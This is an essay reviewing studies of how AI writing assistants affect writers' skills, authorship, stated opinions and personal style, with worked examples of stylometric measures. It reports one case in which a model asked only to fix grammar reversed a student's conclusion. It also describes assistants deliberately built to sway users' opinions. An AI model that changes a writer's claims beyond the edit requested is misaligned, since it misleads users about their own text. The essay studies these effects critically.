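Some studies have followed experienced writers for years, but they measured only assisted performance and did not test what the writers could do alone. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compares papers that the same scientists published in 2021–2022 and in 2023–2024, checking the text for signs of AI and counting the papers. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) uses a similar comparison to study how much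 researchers publish and in which journals.

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) is relevant because its questionnaire has professionals rate how well they maintain skills such as writing persuasively, writing clearly and proofreading. But someone who hasn't written a report alone for a year has little basis for judging how well they would do it.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when researchers asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days, keep a diary and then give an interview. Six were students, and the others included a content creator and a private English teacher. Some lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct every English email to a professor, decided that the emails didn't have to be perfect.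 Others postponed tasks until they could use AI again.

All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. Oh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difficulties during the four days as a sign that people had adapted their work to the tool, not that their skills had degraded. The study had no writing test or comparison group, so it can't show which interpretation is right. It also reveals a problem with withdrawal tests, since people who expect the assistant back in a few days have little reason to struggle through a difficult report without it.

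Many experienced writers have kept work from before November 2022, which gives them an advantage as research subjects. Researchers could compare those texts with new ones that the same people write under supervision each year. The old texts would be an imperfect baseline, because colleagues may have edited them and the writers may have had weeks to finish. But those problems would also affect writers who have hardly used AI since, so comparing them with regular users could still show whether the regular users had declined more.

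## Authorship: whose text, whose claims

An experienced writer can use an assistant for years without losing any skill and still send out texts whose claims came from a model. A test of unassisted writing would not detect this loss of authorship, because it measures the writer's ability and the loss is in the assisted text. Researchers look for it by asking people whether a text feels like theirs, trying to work out who decided what it claims, and checking whose name is on it, but these methods often give different answers.

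### Feeling, control and the name on the text

Felt ownership is the writer's sense that a text is their own. Authorial control is the degree to which the writer, not the assistant, decided the text's claims and wording. Public authorship is what readers learn about who wrote the text, usually from a signature, which also shows them whom to hold responsible. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) cites the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which an author must, among other things, approve the final version and take responsibility for the work.

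Four familiar cases show how the three can separate.

| Case | Felt ownership | Authorial control | Public author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A politician's ghostwritten speech | Often strong if the policy is the politician's own | Divided: the politician may settle the claims, the speechwriter the wording | The politician |
| A dictated letter | Strong | Almost entirely the speaker's | The speaker |
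| A heavily edited novel | Usually strong | Shared, but the novelist can refuse changes | The novelist |
| An email built from accepted suggestions | Often strong | The assistant proposes, the sender accepts or refuses | The sender |

Typing is a poor test of authorship. A secretary may type every character of a dictated letter, but the speaker chooses the words.

A politician who tells a speechwriter to include a promise of a rent cap, and then reads the draft carefully, controls the claim but not the phrasing. A politician who first sees the rent cap on the teleprompter controls neither. Listeners can't tell which happened and will hold the politician to the promise either way, which seems fair. Most of them also know that politicians have speechwriters, so presenting the speech as the politician's own deceives few people.

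Being able to refuse a suggestion gives a writer only partial control, since the assistant still determines which options the writer considers. A novelist whose editor wants a different ending can compare it with the one already in the manuscript, but someone accepting suggestions in an email may have nothing to compare them with. Suppose a tenant types "About the broken boiler" and the assistant offers "no rush, whenever suits you". The tenant reads the phrase, thinks it sounds polite and accepts it, though they were free to delete it and would otherwise have asked for a repair by Friday.

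### Questionnaires, overlap and changes of position

Questionnaires can measure felt ownership directly, though the wording matters. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had people rate from 1 to 7 how much they felt like the author of their essay, and separately whether they had felt in control of the writing. Draxler and colleagues asked who a text *should* belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI". Someone might answer that question based on fairness or who did the work, without considering whether the text feels like theirs.

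To estimate who produced the text, researchers compare it with the model's answers. Park and colleagues removed anything the writer had already supplied from those answers and then counted runs of three words:

overlap = three-word runs in the model's answers that reappear in the essay ÷ all three-word runs in the model's answers

The formula divides by the model's output, so it doesn't measure the share of the essay that the writer produced. If a model writes ten drafts of 300 words and the writer submits one of them unchanged, the overlap could be as low as 10%, although the writer composed nothing. Park and colleagues also compared the meaning of the essay with that of the model's answers, which helps detect paraphrase. Neither measure shows whether the writer adopted the model's argument or had already thought of it.

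For control over claims, the most relevant quantity is the change in position:

change in position = position in the finished text − position the writer would have taken alone

Suppose a reader scores essays on rent caps from −2 (firmly against) to +2 (firmly in favour). If a writer's essay would have scored +2 without an assistant but scores 0 with one, it has moved by −2. Nobody can observe what the same person would have written alone on the same occasion, but researchers can ask for people's opinions beforehand, compare randomly assigned groups, or have people and models revise the same draft.

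Comparing groups gives only an average effect, which can hide shifts in individual writers' positions. If half the writers move from +2 to 0 and the other half from −2 to 0, the average change is zero, even though the assistant has changed every writer's position.

### Signing what the AI wrote

Research on this question largely begins with two experiments that Draxler and colleagues ran in 2022 using GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In July, 30 people made postcards from an imagined trip to New York and posted them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, changed up to 30 words in an AI-written postcard, chose one of three others written by the AI, and received one they couldn't alter. They then filled in the author's name.

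Participants felt that all three kinds of AI postcard belonged more to the AI than the postcard they had written alone did. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author or co-author. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect. Tailoring the model to a person's own writing made no clear difference to the effect.

Being able to edit 30 words made people feel more in control than receiving a fixed text, but it did not significantly increase their sense of ownership. With only 30 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

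In December, 96 other people each received two postcards written by an AI, but were told that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written one of them. This time participants picked the authors from a list that included the AI and Sasha. 74% credited the AI and 82% credited Sasha. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the postcard they believed an AI had written (d = 0.21). Several described AI as a tool, like a word processor.

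Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit an AI less readily than a human. They report a chi-squared value of 31.9 for this comparison, but the test they name could give at most 8 for the counts being compared. The difference may therefore be due to chance.

The change between the two experiments is far larger. About a fifth of people credited the AI when the form had an empty box, and about three-quarters did when the AI was on a list. ChatGPT also came out between the experiments, so people may have become more used to naming an AI. Still, a missing credit on a form with an empty box is weak evidence that someone wanted to hide the AI's part, because they may not have thought of naming it.

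### Confidence and ownership within one session

Park and colleagues studied 302 people who had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before each new request to the model, participants rated how confident they were that they could complete the task alone and how much they trusted the model to support them.

Confidence fell by an average of 0.115 points per request on the seven-point scale, and trust rose by 0.111. People made 4.7 requests on average, so each rating changed by about half a point in a typical session. Confidence stayed fairly steady throughout for 57% of people, while 27% finished at least two points lower than they started and 11% dropped by that much but recovered.

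People whose confidence fell used more of the model's wording and ideas than people whose confidence held steady, and they felt less like the author and less in control. They more often asked the model to edit their text directly, whereas people whose confidence recovered more often asked it for feedback. The groups had started with about the same confidence.

These results don't establish that asking for edits lowers confidence or that lower confidence weakens authorship. All 302 people had the model, so confidence might have fallen just as much among people struggling with the same essay alone. The starting question also asked about academic writing in general, while the later ones asked about this particular essay, so anyone who found the topic hard would have appeared to lose confidence even if the model had no effect. Weaker authorship could also lower confidence, because a person who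 sees that the model has written most of the essay may reasonably feel less sure of finishing it alone.

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned students to three levels of AI access, but included only 24 students, eight per group. One group wrote without AI, another could send a chatbot up to three requests and got only short, general guidance, and the third could ask for anything as often as they liked. Human graders gave each group's essays an average score between 88% and 89%.

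Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The other six with unlimited access were unsure. If the limits made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten, so the result justifies little more than a bigger experiment. That experiment should vary the number of requests separately from the kind of answer, because this one restricted both together. Students deciding whether to submit an essay may also be thinking about their university's rules as much as about whose work it is.

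### Essays that stop taking sides

A writer can feel little ownership of an essay and still agree with everything in it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in the claims people make. In the study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 45 wrote without AI, and 55 could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini however they wished.

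The researchers then divided the 55 into 28 light users, who said the model had produced less than 40% of their text, and 27 heavy users. They checked people's estimates against their chats. Many of the light users used the model only to look things up or get advice, and 12 refused to let it write any of the essay.

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative difference, so if 40% of essays written without AI were neutral, about 68% of heavy users' essays would be. Compared with people without AI, heavy users felt that their essays were much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative, but they were about as satisfied with the result and reported about as much struggle. Light users' ratings were similar to those of people without AI.

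The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and people without AI is not randomized. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more inclined to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. People who dislike writing may also have been more likely to use it heavily.

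Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the expected difference would be smaller. If light users were no more neutral than people without AI, the increase across all 55 would be about 34% instead of 69%, and a study of 100 people could easily miss it.

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the neutral essays as a failure to convey what people really thought. To know that, they would have needed to ask for people's opinions before the writing began, but their opening questionnaire covered only AI and writing habits. The model may also have given some people a good reason to change their minds, since "up to a point" is a reasonable answer to whether money leads to happiness.

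### When the model only has to fix the grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second study, which compared how people and models revised the same drafts. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar correction.

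The researchers measured changes in meaning using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision gives a rough measure of how much the meaning changed. The students' revisions moved their essays' embeddings a short distance in various directions, while the models' revisions usually moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

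Embeddings also shift when the wording changes, so a large distance doesn't prove that a claim has changed. The examples are more convincing. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, told to revise the essay for grammar, reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed the "perhaps". The new sentence still said that America was not ready, so it no longer made sense as an argument. A student who checked only the punctuation could easily have submitted it without noticing.

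Abdulhai and colleagues say such changes were frequent, but they give examples instead of a count. In the main analysis, models asked for "grammar edits" also received the expert's comments on claims, evidence and reasoning, so they may have changed the argument because the comments called for it. Without the comments, the shift in meaning was about a third as large for the OpenAI and Google models. The study's "minimal" edits are a worse guide to light editing than its grammar edits, because the prompt for them told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length.

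The study therefore gives good evidence that models can change a writer's claims while tidying the prose, but weaker evidence about how often they do so when asked only to fix grammar. It also left out the step in which a writer reads the revision and rejects parts of it. Finished texts would stay closer to the drafts if writers checked every change, but the chatbot experiments on puzzles showed that people often accept an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

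### Reviewers who sign an AI's judgement

In their third study, Abdulhai and colleagues looked at a type of professional judgement, researchers' reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. A detection program classified about 21% of the 75,000 reviews as written by AI. The conference forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see their names, so anyone who broke the rule was falsely claiming authorship to people whose opinion mattered to them.

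Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as entirely human and one as entirely AI-written, which allowed them to compare the two kinds of review on the same papers. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether other researchers could reproduce the results, and 84% more likely to comment on whether the method would work at a larger scale.

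The AI-written reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper's summary describes this as "a full point higher", which is more than three times the actual difference of 0.3.

The researchers used a language model to sort the comments into categories, and the detection program will have misclassified some reviews. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may also have already had different priorities from their colleagues. Even so, someone who has a model write the whole review leaves the criteria for a good paper to the model. Clarity and reproducibility are both reasonable criteria, but the conference asked for the reviewer's view of which matters more, and an editor who reads the review can't know that this view came from a model.

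### Assistants that favour one opinion

Writers who ask for a whole draft know that the model is supplying the content, but they can more easily mistake suggestions that appear as they type for help with wording. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier work by Arnold and colleagues, who found that people wrote more positive or more negative reviews depending on which way the suggested text leaned.

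In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant's suggestions affect what people think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to generate arguments that it is, others used one set up to generate arguments that it isn't, and a control group wrote without an assistant. Independent judges found that the assistant had affected the opinions expressed in the posts. A survey afterwards found that the participants' own opinions had shifted as well.

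Because the researchers controlled the assistant's opinion, this study gives stronger evidence than the neutral essays on money that writers lose control over their claims. But people took the survey right after writing, and may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just posted. The survey also can't show whether they still held the new opinion a month later.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how the shift happens. They analysed 1,291 of the same writing sessions and interviewed 19 new participants, who watched a replay of their own session and explained what they had been thinking.

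In the interviews, people described starting to form a thought, pausing, and then finding a finished sentence on the screen. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought about social media. The suggestions were easy to agree with, and one participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits accepted a series of critical ones because they "weren't wrong". Another began by reading each suggestion in full but, after about four sentences, was accepting them without reading to the end.

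Most of the 19 still felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position and was comfortable with it, reasoning that they could always change the text back.

The session logs fit these accounts. People with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about connections around the world. When someone had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared anywhere in their text were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 65% higher.

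These odds overstate the assistant's influence, since it continued whatever the writer had typed, so a person who brought up addiction would get suggestions about addiction. The differences between the groups don't have this problem, because they come from the opinion the researchers gave each assistant.

A measure of copied text would miss much of this influence. If someone rejects a suggestion about cyberbullying and then writes three original sentences about cyberbullying, the measure would count those sentences as entirely the writer's own. It would do the same for someone who argues against the suggestion, as two of the interviewees did, even though the assistant chose the subject.

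Bhat and colleagues made their assistant more one-sided than most commercial products, and its suggestions appeared after the writer paused for only a couple of seconds. A less opinionated assistant, or one that waits until the writer asks, would probably have a weaker effect. But *When Stereotypes GTG* cites research in which longer suggestions influenced opinions more, and today's assistants readily write whole paragraphs.

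### Is low ownership a loss at all?

People who say that an AI-written essay doesn't feel like theirs are usually right, so it would be odd to treat the feeling as damage. Draxler's participants had done little to produce the postcards they attributed to the AI, having at most picked one of three or changed up to 30 words. In the MIT study, the ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays, which many of them couldn't quote. A manager who has an assistant write up meeting minutes loses nothing by not feeling like their author. If anything, we should worry more about people who feel they wrote a text when they didn't.

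*From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* (Li, Xian and Du, 2026) provides some support for this objection. It is based on interviews with 50 students at five Chinese universities about work they had done with AI. Students who had let AI supply the main structure or reasoning tended to feel that the work was less their own, and had trouble remembering and explaining it. Those who had planned first, judged the AI's answers and revised them in their own words felt more ownership. Low ownership in these accounts went with knowing the work less well, so it could be a useful warning. A product that made students feel like authors without changing how they worked would remove that warning but wouldn't help them know the work better.

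The objection shows that felt ownership is a poor measure of harm. It doesn't show that nothing is lost, because other people act on what a text claims, whatever its writer feels. The tenant's landlord will take "no rush" literally, and a scientist may have a paper rejected for reasons that no reviewer held. Writers also can't rely on their feelings to warn them. Bhat's interviewees felt in control while the assistant was steering their choice of topics, which is the opposite of the case the objection is based on.

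Defenders of assistants can reply that people have always picked up claims from elsewhere. If a friend mentions cyberbullying and the writer, on reflection, agrees that it matters, the claim becomes the writer's own. The participant who accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong" may have been persuaded this way. So a change in position does not by itself prove that a writer has lost control. Whether they have depends on whether they would stand by the claim after considering what the assistant left out.

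An experiment could test this. After people finish writing with a one-sided assistant, researchers would tell them about its bias, show them equally good suggestions for the other side, and let them revise. A control group could also revise, but without the information or the new suggestions. If both groups left their posts mostly unchanged, it would be fair to say the assistant had persuaded them. If those who saw the other side revised their posts to be closer to what people write without an assistant, the original posts had expressed the assistant's selection of arguments more than the writers' considered views.

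## Individual style and how stylometry measures its loss

A writer can decide every claim in a text and still lose the wording that makes it recognisable as theirs. Individual style is the set of habits that distinguishes one person's texts from other people's. Some people write "but" where others write "however", or join clauses with "and" where others would start a new sentence. Almost none of these habits is unique to one person, but the combination can identify a writer.

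Stylometry is the statistical measurement of writing style. Its basic assumption, according to *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015), is that texts by the same person resemble each other because people use language in idiosyncratic ways. Scholars have mostly used it to settle disputes about authorship. The fifteenth *Oz* book was originally published under L. Frank Baum's name, but *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that its style is closer to Ruth Plumly Thompson's, which agrees with the accepted view that she wrote it. In research on writing assistants, the author of the original is known, and researchers test whether the style can still identify that person after an AI has revised the text.

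### Why common words carry a person's style

Much of the evidence comes from function words, such as "the", "of", "which" and "but", that hold a sentence together but mean little on their own. They appear in texts on any topic, so researchers can compare a letter about a boiler with an essay on rent caps. They are also frequent enough to count reliably, and writers seldom think about them, so a writer's habits in using them are hard to disguise.

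Function words carry only part of a person's style, though. Stropkay and colleagues trained a separate small language model on the books of each of eight novelists, and tested whether each model predicted another book by the same novelist better than it predicted books by the others. With complete texts, this worked for all eight novelists. With only the function words it worked for five, and with only the remaining words for six, perhaps partly because novelists return to the same subjects. With only the grammatical category of each word, it worked for three.

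No single word does much to identify an author. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* that the identifying pattern is spread across many frequent words. Someone who puts a favourite word back into an AI draft therefore restores very little of their style.

### Burrows's Delta

The best-known measure of the distance between two styles is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. The calculation starts with how often each of the most common words occurs in each text, and then standardizes these frequencies:

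z = (word's frequency in this text − its average frequency across all the texts) ÷ typical spread of its frequency across the texts

A z-score of 1.2 for "but" means the text uses "but" 1.2 standard deviations more often than average. Without this standardization, a few very common words would outweigh the rest. When Evert and colleagues left it out, words outside the hundred most frequent had almost no effect on the result.

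Delta is then the average absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores:

Delta = average, over all the words, of |z in text A − z in text B|

Real studies track hundreds of words, but this invented example uses three. Writer W uses "but" and "so" more often than most people do, and "which" less often. Writer V uses all three about as often as most people do.

| | "but" | "which" | "so" | Delta from W | Delta from V |
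| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writer W's usual style | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Writer V's usual style | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0 |
| W's own draft | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| W's draft after AI revision | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

W's draft differs from W's usual style by 0.2 on each word, so Delta, the average difference, is 0.20. After the AI revision, the differences are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and Delta rises to 0.83. The revised draft differs from V's style by only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, a Delta of 0.13, so a program that picks the closest candidate would attribute it to V.

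V had no part in writing the text. V's scores are all close to zero, the average, and the revision moved W's draft towards the average too. The wrong answer shows that W's habits have largely gone from the text, but not that the AI imitated anyone in particular.

In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, Stein and Argamon conclude that Delta should only be used on texts of the same well-defined type. A person's text messages may differ more from their own legal briefs than from a stranger's text messages.

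### What AI revision did to 300 personal stories

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the most detailed test of how AI revision affects these habits. It used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcribed oral histories. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) revised every story once with each of three prompts, producing 2,700 revisions. The prompts asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, simply to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

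Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style, covering function words, vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, and informality. With the plain request for improvement, every marker moved in the same direction for all three models. These are some of the average changes:

| Marker | Change after revision |
| --- | --- |
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Share of function words | −8% |
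| Word length | +9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Vocabulary diversity | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |

The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds oddly calm for someone who is crying.

Several of the thirteen markers overlap, so a change in all thirteen is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If a model replaces repeated words with synonyms, for example, most of the vocabulary measures will change together. The size of the changes is better evidence. The average effect size across the markers varied considerably by model, from 0.60 for GPT-5.4 to 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

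The wording of the request mattered less. Leaving out the word "improve" barely changed the average effect size, which was 1.16 instead of 1.11. Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced it to 0.76, which is 32% smaller but still substantial. That instruction more than halved the changes in emotion words and word length, but reduced the changes in first-person pronouns and the share of function words by only about 10–15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. If so, a writer who asks the model to keep their voice may get a less flowery text that still lacks many of their writing habits.

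The instruction to preserve the author's voice sometimes backfired. In one case, the narrator had described messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy. Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and turned the plain ending into a reflection on quiet happiness, which gave the story a strong voice that wasn't the narrator's.

How much a story changed also depended on its original style. Transcribed speech lost far more contractions than Reddit posts did, while the use of contractions in the more formal written recollections hardly changed. The models seem to shift texts towards one polished register, so people who already write that way lose less of their own style.

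### Tracing a revision back to its original

Van Nuenen also tested whether a revised story still resembled its own original more than any of the other 299. Delta works best on texts of several thousand words, since in a 250-word story a single extra "which" changes the word's frequency by 0.4 percentage points. The main test therefore used statistics on short letter sequences and word length. With the plain request for improvement, the closest original was the right one for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's revisions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. Repeating the test with Delta gave similar results of 15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%.

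These rates may exaggerate how much individuality disappeared. Suppose three writers use words with an average length of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6 letters, and a model adds 0.3 to each. The writers still differ from one another by the same amounts, but the first writer's revision now matches the second writer's original. A shared shift can therefore cause wrong matches even if every difference between the writers survives. Subtracting the average shift before matching would separate its effect from the loss of differences between writers.

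Claude's revisions varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 stylistic features, and on average they lay 9% closer to their common centre. The texts did become more alike, but by much less than a matching rate of 1.7% suggests.

The study also had only one text for each narrator, so it couldn't compare a revision with the same person's other writing. It had no versions by human editors, who might also expand contractions and add commas, so its results don't show how much more of a writer's style an AI removes than a copy-editor would.

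### More words, less individuality

Vocabulary diversity rose by half while the stories became less individual. Both can happen together because repetition is often a habit, and habits make a style recognisable. A narrator might say "anyway" each time they return to the point. If a model changes one "anyway" to "eventually", another to "in any case" and a third to "nevertheless", the story loses one of the narrator's most noticeable habits and gains three words that the model might have put in anyone's story.

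A further check by van Nuenen supports this explanation. GPT-2, an older language model, predicted the revisions by all three models more easily than the originals, even though the revisions had a more varied vocabulary. The difference in predictability was large for GPT-5.4 (d = 1.18) and small for Gemini (d = 0.19).

Language models don't always make vocabulary more diverse. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that when they improved passages from scientific papers, the words became longer but vocabulary diversity fell. This may differ from the result for personal stories because such stories tend to be repetitive and informal, while scientific prose is already dense. A richer vocabulary is poor evidence that a writer's individuality has survived.

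An AI-edited text can pass as human writing even if it has lost the habits that would identify its author. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares texts that models wrote with human texts that models edited. Stylometry distinguished the generated texts from purely human ones much better than it distinguished the edited texts.

### Editing an AI draft back into one's own style

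Van Nuenen's narrators had no chance to correct the revisions, but participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) did. The 81 participants wrote texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each wrote some alone. For the others, they supplied the details, got a draft of about 150 words from a model, and edited it to sound like themselves. The researchers compared these edited drafts with the same people's unassisted writing.

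Baumler and colleagues measured similarity with a program trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts closer to each person's unassisted writing (effect size 0.55), and closer to that person's style than to other participants' styles. Some edits were as small as replacing "assistance" with "help", and even typos and unusual punctuation made the drafts more like the person's own writing. But the edited drafts remained much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone (effect size 1.43).

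The participants rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the program's measurements. They may have overlooked traces of the AI, or the program may have measured features that people don't regard as part of their style.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the edited drafts, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The program might compare someone's edited wedding vows with an apology they had written alone, and people write the two differently. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how well the edited drafts captured each person's style.

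### Traces of a native language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first. Other native speakers of that first language share these habits, so they aren't strictly individual, but they are part of how a person's English sounds. They are also useful for research, because a program's guess about a writer's native language can be checked against the correct answer.

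Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, took 450 English essays by learners from nine native-language backgrounds and produced versions with increasingly heavy editing. They hid names and places that might reveal a writer's native language, then had GPT-4o guess the language.

| Version of the essay | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- |
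| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by a human expert | 85.1% |
| Minimal corrections by a specialised program | 84.2% |
| AI asked to correct the grammar | 64.9% |
| AI asked to rewrite, keeping meaning and tone | 28.7% |

Random guesses among the nine languages would be right about 11% of the time. Since removing the errors lowered accuracy by only about four points, most of the evidence must be in phrasing and in how writers present a point. One Hindi speaker, for example, kept introducing statements with "As we know". The phrase remained after grammar correction, but the full rewrite reduced its use, and GPT-4o then classified the writer as Chinese.

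The difference between minimal correction and AI grammar correction is the most relevant to everyday use. Both requests were only to fix the grammar, but the chatbot also smoothed the phrasing, and correct guesses fell by another 20 points. The experiment did not give writers a chance to review the edits, and they might have rejected some of them.

The change looks smaller in published research. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained programs to identify authors' language backgrounds from abstracts of computational linguistics papers. They tested eight groups, including British and American English, with 50 abstracts per group in each of three periods. The better program correctly classified 73% of abstracts from 2015 or earlier, 65% from 2016–2022, and 63% from 2023–2025.

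So most of the decline came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Utami and Sasano note that it coincided with the spread of neural machine translation, which produces fluent translations of whole sentences. The later drop was not statistically significant, but with 400 abstracts per period, the data are roughly consistent with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 8, so they don't rule out an effect from language models.

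The trend also differed between languages. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify as before. Utami and Sasano speculate that Chinese researchers use different models, but they have no data on which tools anyone used. They inferred authors' backgrounds from names and affiliations, and changes in research topics could also have affected the results.

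Language models can remove more of these traces than have disappeared so far. When Utami and Sasano had two models rewrite the oldest abstracts, the same program's accuracy fell from 73% to 38% with one model and 48% with the other. They treat this as an upper limit, because researchers don't usually have a model rewrite everything. Cong and Zhu's study of 627,000 papers, *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), found that non-native speakers and junior researchers were among those whose style shifted most, towards that of established researchers.

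### Has the writer changed, or only the text?

All these studies measure texts, and an assisted text can lack its author's style even when the author can still write that way. A Japanese researcher whose abstracts now read like an American's may write to friends in the same English as ten years ago. Years of reading and accepting an assistant's sentences may also have changed how the researcher writes without it. A study of assisted texts can't distinguish these cases.

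To find out whether a person's own style has changed, researchers would need several texts that the person wrote unassisted before using an assistant, and several more after long use. One text from each period isn't enough, because nobody writes in exactly the same way twice. The relevant quantity is how far the old texts differ from the new ones beyond that ordinary variation:

change in style = average Delta between old and new texts − average Delta between texts from the same period

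Suppose texts that writer W wrote in the same year differ by 0.20 on average, while W's old and new texts differ by 0.45. W's style has then changed by 0.25. If similar people who hardly use AI changed by 0.15 over the same years, AI might account for the remaining 0.10. Because a writer's style may change a lot for other reasons, such as taking up poetry, researchers would also have to check whether W's style moved towards the AI's. For example, they could test whether W's new texts are closer than the old ones to AI revisions of the old texts.

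Several things besides AI could change a person's style:

- **Age and experience.** Comparing students with non-users of the same age helps, as does a comparison with professionals. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) includes such a comparison, to check whether students' reports have become more like those of experts.
- **Genre.** An engineer who becomes a manager may go from writing technical reports to writing emails. The old and new texts should therefore be of the same type.
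- **Topic.** Function words reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a story about one's childhood needs more first-person pronouns than a story about a neighbour's. Giving everyone a similar mix of topics in both periods would help.
- **Hidden AI use.** If people secretly use an assistant for the new texts, researchers will mistake the assistant's style for theirs.

Hidden use is probably the hardest of these to deal with afterwards, because people may not admit to it and AI editing is hard to detect. *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (2025) suggests that teachers build a profile of each student's style from supervised assignments and compare later work with it. This could reveal a suspicious essay, but it could show that the student has changed only if the later work were supervised too.

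People who never use an assistant still read AI-written emails and webpages, and may pick up some of the same writing habits as people who do. If so, using them as a comparison group and subtracting their change in style would hide the part of AI's influence that both groups share.

### Studies that come close

*Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (Mak and Walasek, 2025) analysed 4,820 reports that 2,000 psychology students wrote between 2016 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the reports became more formal than earlier trends predicted, and more positive in tone, but grades didn't change. Old reports rewritten by GPT models resembled the newer reports, which suggests that AI caused at least part of the shift. Words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common until 2024 but declined in 2025, possibly because students were removing them.

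The University of Warwick's *Positive & Polished* tracks whole cohorts and doesn't assess any individual's use of AI. No student disclosed using AI, although the guidelines on doing so were clear. The reports were ordinary coursework, so the study provides good evidence that submitted work has changed but can't show whether the students now write differently by themselves.

*Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) comes closer to the design because it compares the messages that each of 2,100 people posted on the chat platform Discord before and after November 2022. People presumably type most chat messages without help, so these are closer to unassisted writing than coursework is.

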